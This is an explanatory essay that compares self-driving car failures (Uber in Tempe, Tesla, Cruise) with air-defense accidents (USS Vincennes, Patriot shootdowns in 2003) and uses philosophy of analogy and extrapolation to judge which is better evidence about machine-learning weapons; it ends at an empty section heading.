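# Self-driving car failures and air-defense accidents as evidence about machine-learning weapons

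## The dispute over which past failures to learn from

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons, including air-defense batteries, for decades. They are now adding machine learning, in which software is fitted to example data instead of following criteria that an engineer wrote. Because armed forces publish little about how the newer weapons perform, people who argue about the risks reason from past failures of other systems. They disagree about whether air-defense accidents involving a warship and a missile battery or the failures of self-driving cars are a better guide to how a weapon that recognizes targets by machine learning might fail.

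The warship, the USS Vincennes, was a US Navy cruiser with a computerized air-defense system called Aegis. On July 3, 1988, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from the American diplomatic history archive ADST. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending toward them at fighter speed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

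The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews killed three airmen when they shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions) and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, published by Brookings, Kelsey Atherton retells both shootdowns as a lesson for weapons that use AI.

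The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system, one that performs the whole driving task. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator in the driver's seat was distracted by her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labeled her a pedestrian or predicted her path.

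Tesla's collisions involve driver assistance, which steers and brakes but which a human driver must supervise at all times. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of autonomous vehicles, lists a Model X that sped up in the three seconds before it hit a damaged highway barrier, killing its driver. It also lists another Tesla whose software did not identify a truck crossing its path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

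Writers on military AI already use self-driving car failures as evidence. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian deaths caused by teams of soldiers and AI, examines the Tempe crash. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues from such cases that weapons with AI will have reliability problems similar to those of self-driving cars.

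### Written rules and fitted networks

Much of the disagreement is about how a system labels objects. Rule-based classification uses written criteria. For example, a hypothetical air-defense rule labels a radar track a possible attacker if it moves faster than 500 knots, flies below 10,000 feet and points within five degrees of the ship. An engineer chose each number, and an auditor can read it. If the radar measures speed and height correctly, the rule does not flag an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 400 knots, because the airliner is too slow and too high.

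Learned perception systems are trained on labeled examples, without anyone writing down what each object looks like. For example, people might label each of 100,000 photographs "truck", "bicycle" or "pedestrian". A neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of the three labels. The training program compares these scores with the label a person gave and shifts each number a little in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to that label. It repeats this many times over the whole collection.

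*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls this by its usual name, supervised learning, and describes the usual check, in which developers split the data at random, fit the model on one part and test it on the other. Because both parts come from the same collection, a good score shows that the network works on photographs like the ones it learned from, but is much weaker evidence that it will work on a different road or in a different war.

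The two methods are therefore likely to fail in different ways. A written rule fails when its author did not foresee some case or when it is given bad measurements, and an investigator can afterwards identify the criterion that the wrong object met. A fitted network can fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, use the common term "brittleness" for the way performance often drops quickly outside the training data, even under changes that a human would expect to be irrelevant. They give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Engineers have to test for such errors because no single criterion explains them and they cannot be found by reading the network.

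An ordinary image classifier is hard to predict because it may give different labels to two images that a person would call the same. Cummings attributes the trouble to the "inherent non-determinism" of neural networks, but that description is loose, since a trained classifier of this kind gives essentially the same answer to the same image every time.

The difference is also one of degree, since people also apply rules in conditions that the rules' writers did not expect. The US Army sent its Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, but the sky above the crews was full of friendly aircraft.

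Machine learning doesn't require a camera either. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) trained several classifiers on speed, position, acceleration, turn rate and radar cross-section, much the same measurements that a written air-defense rule would use. The classifiers sorted flying objects into eight types, such as fighter, bomber and airliner. Written rules then combined the type with the object's movement to label its intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The accuracy was 88% for type and 93% for intent, but the researchers generated the data themselves because no public dataset exists, so the figures are weak evidence of performance in combat. Since one system can contain both learned and written components, whether it is rule-based or learned should be asked of each component separately.

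### The perception-to-action chain

A wrong label causes harm only when something acts on it. The perception-to-action chain, which connects the sensor to the brake or missile, has six links. Sensing collects raw data from radar, cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Classification labels what the sensors detect. Tracking and prediction combine successive detections into one moving object and estimate where it will go. In practice they run alongside classification, and each uses the other's output. A decision rule uses the label and predicted path to determine whether to brake, warn, fire or do nothing. Human supervision includes anyone who can approve or interrupt that action. The last link is the organization that set the limits, trained the operators and decided how many to assign.

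The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes most of this chain for Uber's car, and Atherton gives enough detail to reconstruct it for a Patriot battery in 2003.

| Link | Uber's test car, 2018 | Patriot battery, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One lidar, eight radars, ten cameras | Phased-array radar, plus a radio exchange (IFF) by which friendly aircraft identify themselves |
| Classification | Vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other" | Aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile |
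| Tracking and prediction | Heading and speed, then several possible paths based on the object's label and past positions | Track of the target and a calculated point of interception |
| Decision rule | Change course or brake if the paths cross; in an emergency, hold back planned braking for one second | Rules for firing, in automatic or manual mode |
| Human supervision | One operator, who must take over in an emergency | A crew that can override the system |
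| Organization | Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked on the one who remained | The Army planned for heavy missile attack; one battery lacked its communications equipment |

The links do not fail independently, because each one depends on the output of others. When Uber's software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other" and treated it as stationary. A change of label could therefore make the software treat a person walking steadily across a road as a new, stationary object, even while the lidar was still detecting her. Engineers had written these rules, so the crash that people cite as the standard example of learned perception failing also involved a failure of hand-written rules at the next link. Atherton draws a similar lesson from the Patriot: communication, identification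 and fire control can each break down at a different point, and it is hard to predict how the breakdowns will combine.

Errors along the chain are either false alarms, in which the system reports a hazard or target that is not there, or misses, in which it fails to report one that is. Uber introduced its one-second hold on emergency braking, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Some Teslas have braked hard for obstacles that did not exist, while the Tesla that never registered the crossing truck is an example of a miss. The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns were false alarms, in which crew or computer reported an attacker when none was coming. The Tempe crash could be classed as a miss by the software, but not by the sensors, which detected the pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software determined that a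 collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Three kinds of system under one name

The phrase "AI weapon" covers machines with little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that participants in the debate should name the system instead of saying "AI", because a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. They sort military AI by the job it does, but three broader categories are enough for choosing which past failures to compare it with.

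Rule-based air defense, such as Patriot and Aegis, is the oldest of them. The computer detects and tracks objects, applies written criteria, and presents the result to a crew or, in some modes, fires.

Weapons with learned target recognition use a fitted model to find the target. Wood and colleagues describe modules from Ukrainian firms that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. They also cite South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can lock on to fixed targets without the operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues point out is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. The comparison is crude, since the developers presumably picked the frames with care and variety matters more than running time, but it shows that the number of images alone is weak evidence about reliability.

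A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, including targets, for people who then decide. It does not fire weapons itself, so its errors take effect only when a person accepts them. Militaries have had such software since the 1970s. The first systems used elaborate hand-built decision trees, and developers have since moved from writing rules toward training on data. The best-known recent example is Israel's Lavender, which gives individuals a risk score and ranks them as possible targets. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

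The most cited official definition of an autonomous weapon, in the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, depends on whether a system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a base definition of autonomous systems as ones that act without human input at the time. Neither definition mentions learning, so a Patriot in automatic mode and a drone with a neural network can both qualify. This helps explain why the air-defense accidents entered the argument about machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want regulators to focus instead on systems that cannot function without machine learning and that contribute to the use of force, whether or not a human oversees them. That would include some decision-support software but not the Patriot of 2003.

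In February 2026 Cummings wrote that the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based. She gives no count, and secrecy would make one difficult. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems from public sources dated 2019 to 2024 and mark 14 of them as deployed, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it. The list doesn't contradict Cummings. A system could qualify by being unmanned or by using AI, so its inclusion doesn't prove that it uses learned target recognition, and a few dozen new types can coexist with a much larger stock of older ones. Her statement also covers only weapons, not decision-support software.

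If she is right, her own analogue fits only a minority of the weapons now in service. She knows this, and argues for studying cars because significant efforts are under way to put neural networks into weapons. Whether the warship or the car is the better precedent therefore depends on the weapon. For a Patriot battery, the shootdowns of 2003 are failures of an earlier version of the same machine, and Tesla crashes add little to what they show about its classification rules. For a drone that picks out tanks in a camera image, the road crashes are the closer precedent for errors in classification, while the Patriot cases remain useful for the later stage, when a crew has seconds to question the computer's recommendation. A system that ranks targets from phone records resembles neither the car nor the missile battery in what it senses, and the nearest precedent may be the crew of the Vincennes,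 who misread correct data. For a design like the one that Bhutia and colleagues tested, the road crashes are relevant to the component that identifies the aircraft, and the air-defense accidents to the rules that judge its intent.

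## What makes one failure good evidence about another system

A drone that recognizes tanks uses a camera and a neural network, as a Tesla does, but it is operated by an army against an enemy, as a Patriot missile battery is. Counting these resemblances does not settle whether the Tesla or the Patriot is the better guide to how the drone will fail. Philosophers of science have long studied when a finding about one system is evidence about another, and their work provides a test that can be applied to cars, missile batteries and drones.

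### Resemblance and cause

An argument from analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it, says that one system resembles another in some known respects and has some further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. Bad arguments can fit this form as easily as good ones. For example, "has the same color as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same color tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do too.

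The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an acceptable analogy in science must meet three requirements. The two systems must share observable properties. The feature carried over from one to the other must be causally connected with those properties. Finally, the new system must not have been shown to lack properties or causes essential to the known one. Physicists, for example, modeled heat conduction on fluid flow. By Hesse's standard, that analogy failed once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

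Paul Bartha's later account starts with the known case instead of a general comparison. The person making the argument must first explain how the shared features led to the outcome there, which identifies the features that mattered. They must then ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case or whether some critical difference rules it out. On this account, the difference between a car's wheels and a drone's rotors matters only if the wheels contributed to the failure.

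A resemblance can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple organisms could live on Mars. The analogy is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer and therefore less like Antarctica than Mars is today, because cold hinders life.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that each analogy depends on particular facts about the two systems, and Bartha (2020) agrees with him that there is no universal schema for analogies. The facts about a car or a missile battery have to come from people who know how it works.

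### Carrying a cause to a new setting

Even a well-understood cause may not have the same effect elsewhere. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright 2012) describes a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that combined feeding, health care and lessons for pregnant women on how to nourish their children. World Bank evaluators credited it and other nutrition programs with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition in the areas it covered. Bangladesh copied the program, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the areas with the program as in those without it, even though carers in the program areas knew more about looking after children.

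Cartwright's general point is that a cause seldom acts alone. In simplified form, she writes the causal law as

Y = a + bX + W

where Y is the outcome, X is the cause of interest, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is a baseline. The term b stands for all the supporting factors that X needs in order to act. If those factors are missing, b is zero and X does nothing, however large its effect was in the original study. To carry a finding across, one needs evidence that the same law holds in the new setting and that the supporting factors are present there. They need not be present everywhere: *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) requires only that some individuals in the new setting have the complete set.

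Uber's test car fits the equation well. A change of label (X) spoiled the predicted path (Y) because of a supporting factor, a hand-written rule that discarded the object's tracking history when its label changed. The same unstable labels could send a missile to the wrong place in a weapon with a similar rule, but they would do little harm by this route if the weapon's tracker kept the history, even if its neural network were identical to Uber's.

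Checking for supporting factors raises what philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To show that two systems are alike enough, an investigator may need to learn so much about the new one that the old one is no longer needed. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, examines Daniel Steel's proposed solution, comparative process tracing. The investigator works out the mechanism in the known system, then compares the two systems only where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that any effect must pass through. Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mold toxin that causes cancer in animals. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. By Steel's account, researchers could compare a late step in how animals and humans process the toxin without tracing every earlier step in humans. *Extrapolation,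 Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes this method as more detailed than older accounts of analogy but no different in spirit.

Khosrowi objects that the toxin research explained cancers that had already occurred, whereas it is harder to predict what will happen where nobody has yet tried something. If no one in a region has ever received a free mosquito net, no statistics from that region can show whether people would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. He suggests interviewing people who know the place, or testing one part of the mechanism separately, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Outsiders who want to predict a new weapon's failures face much the same problem. Their equivalent of the mosquito test is to run the weapon's classifier without connecting it to anything that can fire.

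### A test for a close analogue

Together, these accounts give a test for each link of the perception-to-action chain. A past failure supports a claim about a link in a weapon only if the weapon shares the mechanism that caused the failure at that link and no known difference between the two systems would reverse the result.

Many differences change only the size of an effect, but some reverse it. In Khosrowi's example, extra lessons help pupils in one school but lower test scores in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Something similar could happen with false alarms if a carmaker sets its software to brake on weak evidence and a weapons developer sets a similar network to hold fire until the evidence is strong. The car will tend to brake for objects that don't exist, while the weapon will tend to ignore real targets. The car's false alarms would then be poor evidence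 that the weapon fires at targets that aren't there, even though both networks produce the same uncertain scores.

An analogue that passes the test still supports only a modest conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a claim more probable from those that show only that it deserves investigation. A single crash can show that a kind of failure deserves investigation in a weapon, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the weapon would fail.

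The test may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, crooked path and swift motion. He suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment to find out, although he knew of no causal connection between this property and the other twelve. By the same reasoning, a long run of similar failures in many learned systems could justify looking for them in weapons before anyone understands the cause.

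### The argument from cars

Cummings reasons from cars to weapons in roughly four steps, of which she leaves the last mostly unstated:

1. Armed forces do not share data on how AI performs on the battlefield, so outsiders cannot study its failures directly.
2. Self-driving cars rely on neural networks to recognize what is around them, and weapons with computer vision use, or will use, the same kind of network.
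3. Companies must report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged, and the reports reveal recurring kinds of failure.
4. The networks themselves cause those failures, and nothing peculiar to driving does.

The problems she expects weapons to share include detections of things that are not there and poor handling of uncertainty.

Military secrecy is why we need an analogue, but it doesn't show that cars are a good one. The crash record is more useful for judging that. Cummings sorts crashes in San Francisco into missed detections, possible false detections, planning mistakes, and errors in response to unexpected actions by others. Possible false detections are the largest group. By her account, developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, and the other two kinds became apparent after companies put the cars on real streets. She infers that armed forces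 that test only in simulation may never discover how their weapons fail.

The argument depends most on the premise that self-driving cars and machine-learning weapons use the same kind of network. Without it, the crash reports would be evidence about little besides cars. The premise is true in that developers build and train the networks by similar methods. But a network that finds pedestrians and one that finds tanks learn from different images, often from different sensors, and the similarity supports the argument only if the networks caused the crashes.

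That is hard to establish for some of her main evidence. She acknowledges that nobody knows what causes the false detections, though she mentions shadows and low sun as possibilities. If shadows are the cause, a drone guided by an ordinary camera could well have the same problem, but a radar-guided missile would not. Until someone finds the cause, the inference from false detections, like Franklin's, is a good reason to run tests but a weak basis for predicting the results.

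Cummings's leading example of poor handling of uncertainty is a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the curb. Cummings says the car "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory. She also points out that self-driving cars have no sensors that can detect objects underneath them. A missing sensor would explain much of the failure, whether or not the car used neural networks. The lack of memory also isn't true of all self-driving software, since Uber's used an object's past positions to predict its path.

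Cummings says that every company operating self-driving cars relies on remote staff who interpret scenes for the car or take control of it. Weapons move too fast for that kind of help. This difference strengthens her case, because cars fail in these ways even with remote help, and there is no reason to think weapons would do better for lacking it.

Her recommendations also need less support than her prediction does. She opposes an outright ban and wants governments to build physical ranges for testing military AI. A test range is justified if the failures seen on roads might plausibly occur in weapons. Her separate case against generative AI in weapons rests largely on tests of GPT-4 and other models that are now several generations old.

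### The argument from air defense

People who prefer the air-defense accidents as evidence start with the machine's purpose. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, examines the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns in *Machine Failing*. He calls air-defense systems like these "reference classes" for AI in weapons because their software already helps to track, target and shoot. He also warns that lessons from airlines and air traffic control may not carry over, because they put safety first, while armed forces have to balance it against beating an enemy.

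Ding's warning applies better to airlines than to experimental cars. Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking also traded one risk for another. But a car that brakes on uncertain data usually risks no more than a collision from behind, whereas a missile crew that waits for certainty may be killed.

Whether two systems make the same kind of decision matters more than whether they face similar time pressure. According to Ding, the crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to when they decided to fire, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Uber's car had less than six seconds. Self-driving cars work under greater time pressure than either crew did, but they don't have to determine whether the object ahead intends to attack them.

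Road crashes offer no direct evidence about how well a system tells friend from foe, because a car has to avoid everyone. If it labels a cyclist a pedestrian, it still must not hit that person. A weapon has to separate what it may hit from what it must not, so one wrong label can make it attack the wrong target. Ding reports that trouble interpreting identification friend or foe signals was central to the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents.

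The remaining argument is about military organization. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has studied Patriot units for over 35 years, told Ding that an early set of Patriot controls was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already paid for it. Ding attributes such failures to "waterfall" development, in which a contractor works from fixed written requirements and the soldiers who will use the system try it only near the end, when changes are expensive.

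In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long.

In this account, the accidents result from the way the Army and its contractors develop software. The same process could just as easily cause failures in software that contains a neural network, so the old accidents are relevant to new weapons. But the explanation also applies outside combat. Ding's other cases are a destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017, partly because of confusing touch-screen steering, and the software that scheduled flights out of Kabul in 2021. He also notes that NASA's contracts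 have sometimes limited what astronauts could contribute on safety. If the explanation covers steering and spacecraft, the Patriot's lethal purpose matters less than his choice of cases suggests, and a civilian developer that ignored its own test drivers could be a relevant precedent too.

The argument is weakest on classification, because a rule-based Patriot's misclassifications are little evidence of how a trained network fails. Ding accepts that current AI differs from older software in many ways, but he thinks scholars and policymakers focus too much on what is new.

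### Different evidence for different links

Ding and Cummings conflict less than they seem to. Ding's warning is about airlines and air traffic control, not self-driving cars, and Cummings discusses no air-defense accident. Cummings's evidence is mostly about sensing, classification and planning, while Ding's is mostly about operators' displays, crews and the organizations that supply them. Someone who accepts the test above can use both if they treat each case as evidence only about the links where the weapon has the same failure mechanism.

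Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, in effect already reasons from civilian machines to weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he uses toasters, thermostats, cruise control and self-driving cars to explain how people lose control of a machine. He then introduces "damage potential", the harm that a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes, so it applies to cars as well as weapons. He has also used the Patriot shootdowns as an example of what theorists call normal accidents, which are failures that sooner or later occur in any complex system whose parts affect one another quickly. *Bad, mad, and cooked* also draws on a civilian failure, the Tempe crash, in discussing military systems.

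Dividing the evidence by link makes it easy to miss failures that arise between links, as the theory of normal accidents makes clear. In 1979 American warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding recounts that data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. An engineer who compared the tape only with other tapes, and the circuit only with other circuits, would have had little reason to expect the alarm.

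## Investigations of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Most of what outsiders know about the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655, the Tornado and the F/A-18 comes from military officers who investigated their own forces or those of an ally. More evidence is public about Flight 655, because the Vincennes recorded its radar measurements second by second and the Pentagon published much of the analysis. For the two Patriot shootdowns, the public has only a six-page British summary on the Tornado, an American summary on the F/A-18 and a few unclassified passages from secret reports.

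### Iran Air Flight 655

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a staff officer at US Central Command, arrived in Bahrain two days after the shootdown to investigate it. His team questioned the crews of the Vincennes and two nearby warships. A courier took the Aegis computer tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, where engineers reconstructed the airliner's path and which buttons the console operators had pressed. They could not recover what the captain and the two senior officers beside him had done at their own consoles. Fogarty had asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder but did not have it.

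The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Fogarty's findings and his superiors' comments. The table compares the tapes with the message the Vincennes sent its headquarters after the shootdown.

| | Aegis tapes, as the first missile left | Crew's message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
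| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III (used by all aircraft), 6760 | Mode II (military), 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |

The evidence that the airliner was climbing is strong. The ship's radar and the airliner's own transponder gave separate altitude readings, and both rose steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides also remembered a climbing aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's findings contradicted that account. A military investigator had little reason to invent a finding that embarrassed his own side, so this part of his report is easier to trust than his opinion that Iran shared the blame.

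The military code was probably a genuine signal, so the failure was one of tracking, in which a person using a badly designed control assigned a reply to the wrong object. Soon after takeoff, the ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner and set his console to accept transponder replies from that distance. The setting did not follow the airliner toward the ship, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed on Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. Radio signals traveled unusually far in that day's weather, and Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The supervisor attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14, although the main Aegis track file never held a military code for the airliner.

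The false altitude reports were a simpler human error. The reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to the story they already expect. Fogarty also considered that the petty officer may have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude. The airliner did descend through the reported 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the missile struck.

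Captain Will Rogers had little chance to catch the mistake. He was fighting Iranian gunboats, and his large screens did not display altitude. The ship had detected the airliner about seven minutes before he fired, but he had known of it as a possible threat for only three minutes and 40 seconds, close to the four minutes that Ding gives. One of his officers called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Crew members aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled identifying a pilgrim flight and reporting it to a senior officer, who did not remember hearing this. They gave these accounts after learning what the plane was, so their memories are weaker evidence than the tapes.

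Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and also argued that Rogers would have treated the aircraft the same way if nobody had called it an F-14, because it would still have been labeled "unidentified assumed hostile". According to a less heavily redacted copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report, that label came from standing instructions for ships to mark "all" tracks that began in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered a correction.

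If Crowe was right, the most important failure was in the decision rule, which required the airliner's pilot to show that his plane was harmless when he had little chance to do so. The ship's crew counted his silence as evidence that the plane was hostile. But the ship's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the distress frequency.

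Crowe also pointed out that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, which was the crew's job. The best-known accident in automated air defense therefore involved no classification error by a machine. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

### The Tornado

A Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator of the British Tornado early on March 23, 2003, as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry worked in parallel with US Army investigators. The board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published the board's conclusions in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

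In this case the computer did make the classification. Patriot software classified targets as hostile missiles based on their flight profile and other characteristics. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among them. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in existence worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending toward the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

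The lack of an IFF reply also counted toward the classification. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board concluded a reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board believed this may have made the codes harder to obtain. It also thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

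The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules allowed it to fire in self-defense. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and this would probably have saved the aircraft. In Uber's car, by contrast, reclassification disrupted the software's predictions.

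The British board named eight contributory factors, at least five of them on the Patriot side. They include the aircraft's silent transponder, the Patriot's classification of targets, the rules for firing, the crew's training, and the battery's deployment without its communications equipment. The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one is more useful to weapon designers because it covers what was wrong with the rules as well as whether the crew obeyed them.

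### The F/A-18

Less is public about the Navy jet that Patriots shot down near Karbala, in central Iraq, on April 2, 2003. Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later, which Thomas Ricks described in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004). A Patriot battery identified the jet as an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also took the jet for a missile and concluded it was aimed at the battery or the troops it was defending. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command center ordered two missiles launched.

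The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose that each battery mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If the errors are independent, both batteries will be wrong about one aircraft in a million. If the errors share a cause, such as the same software, both could be wrong about almost one in 1,000, and the second report would add almost no evidence. The summary did not explain why anyone took the jet for a much faster ballistic missile, so it is unclear how far the two errors had the same cause.

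Riggs (2004), a reporter who had traveled with a Patriot battery during the war, asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems in the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. A CBS report on his experiences, quoted in a press article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes operators seeing false targets labeled as ballistic missiles. Some of those targets did not exist at all. Phantom tracks would not by themselves explain why a real aircraft, the F/A-18, received the wrong label. The failure involved classification and a command center that treated repeated reports as confirmation, but its technical cause remains publicly unknown.

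### Eleven engagements

After the two shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defense center asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot units had made these mistakes. The laboratory's staff read the secret reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Fratricide made up 18% of the engagements, a rate he calls unacceptable.

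The 18% is a poor estimate of any long-run rate because there were so few engagements. Even if the engagements had been independent random trials, which they were not, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the shootdowns with the about 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft had flown. Patriots shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. This rate is consistent with Hawley's 18% because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error can account for a large share of the times a battery fires. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

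The board's full report is secret. In its public summary, the board acknowledged that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it criticized the encrypted IFF system, which "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It judged Patriot's largely automatic way of operating a poor match for so much friendly traffic and recommended giving operators more control.

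Hawley traces the failures back to earlier operational tests, which had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers had not fully corrected this, and the crews' training did not cover it. Many users still believed that a Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's board of inquiry, which he quotes, concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley's field is human performance, which may incline him to look for causes there, but the Defense Science Board also criticized how the Army had trained operators to trust the software. More alert crews could not have fully compensated for a known weakness they had not been told about.

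### The USS Gettysburg

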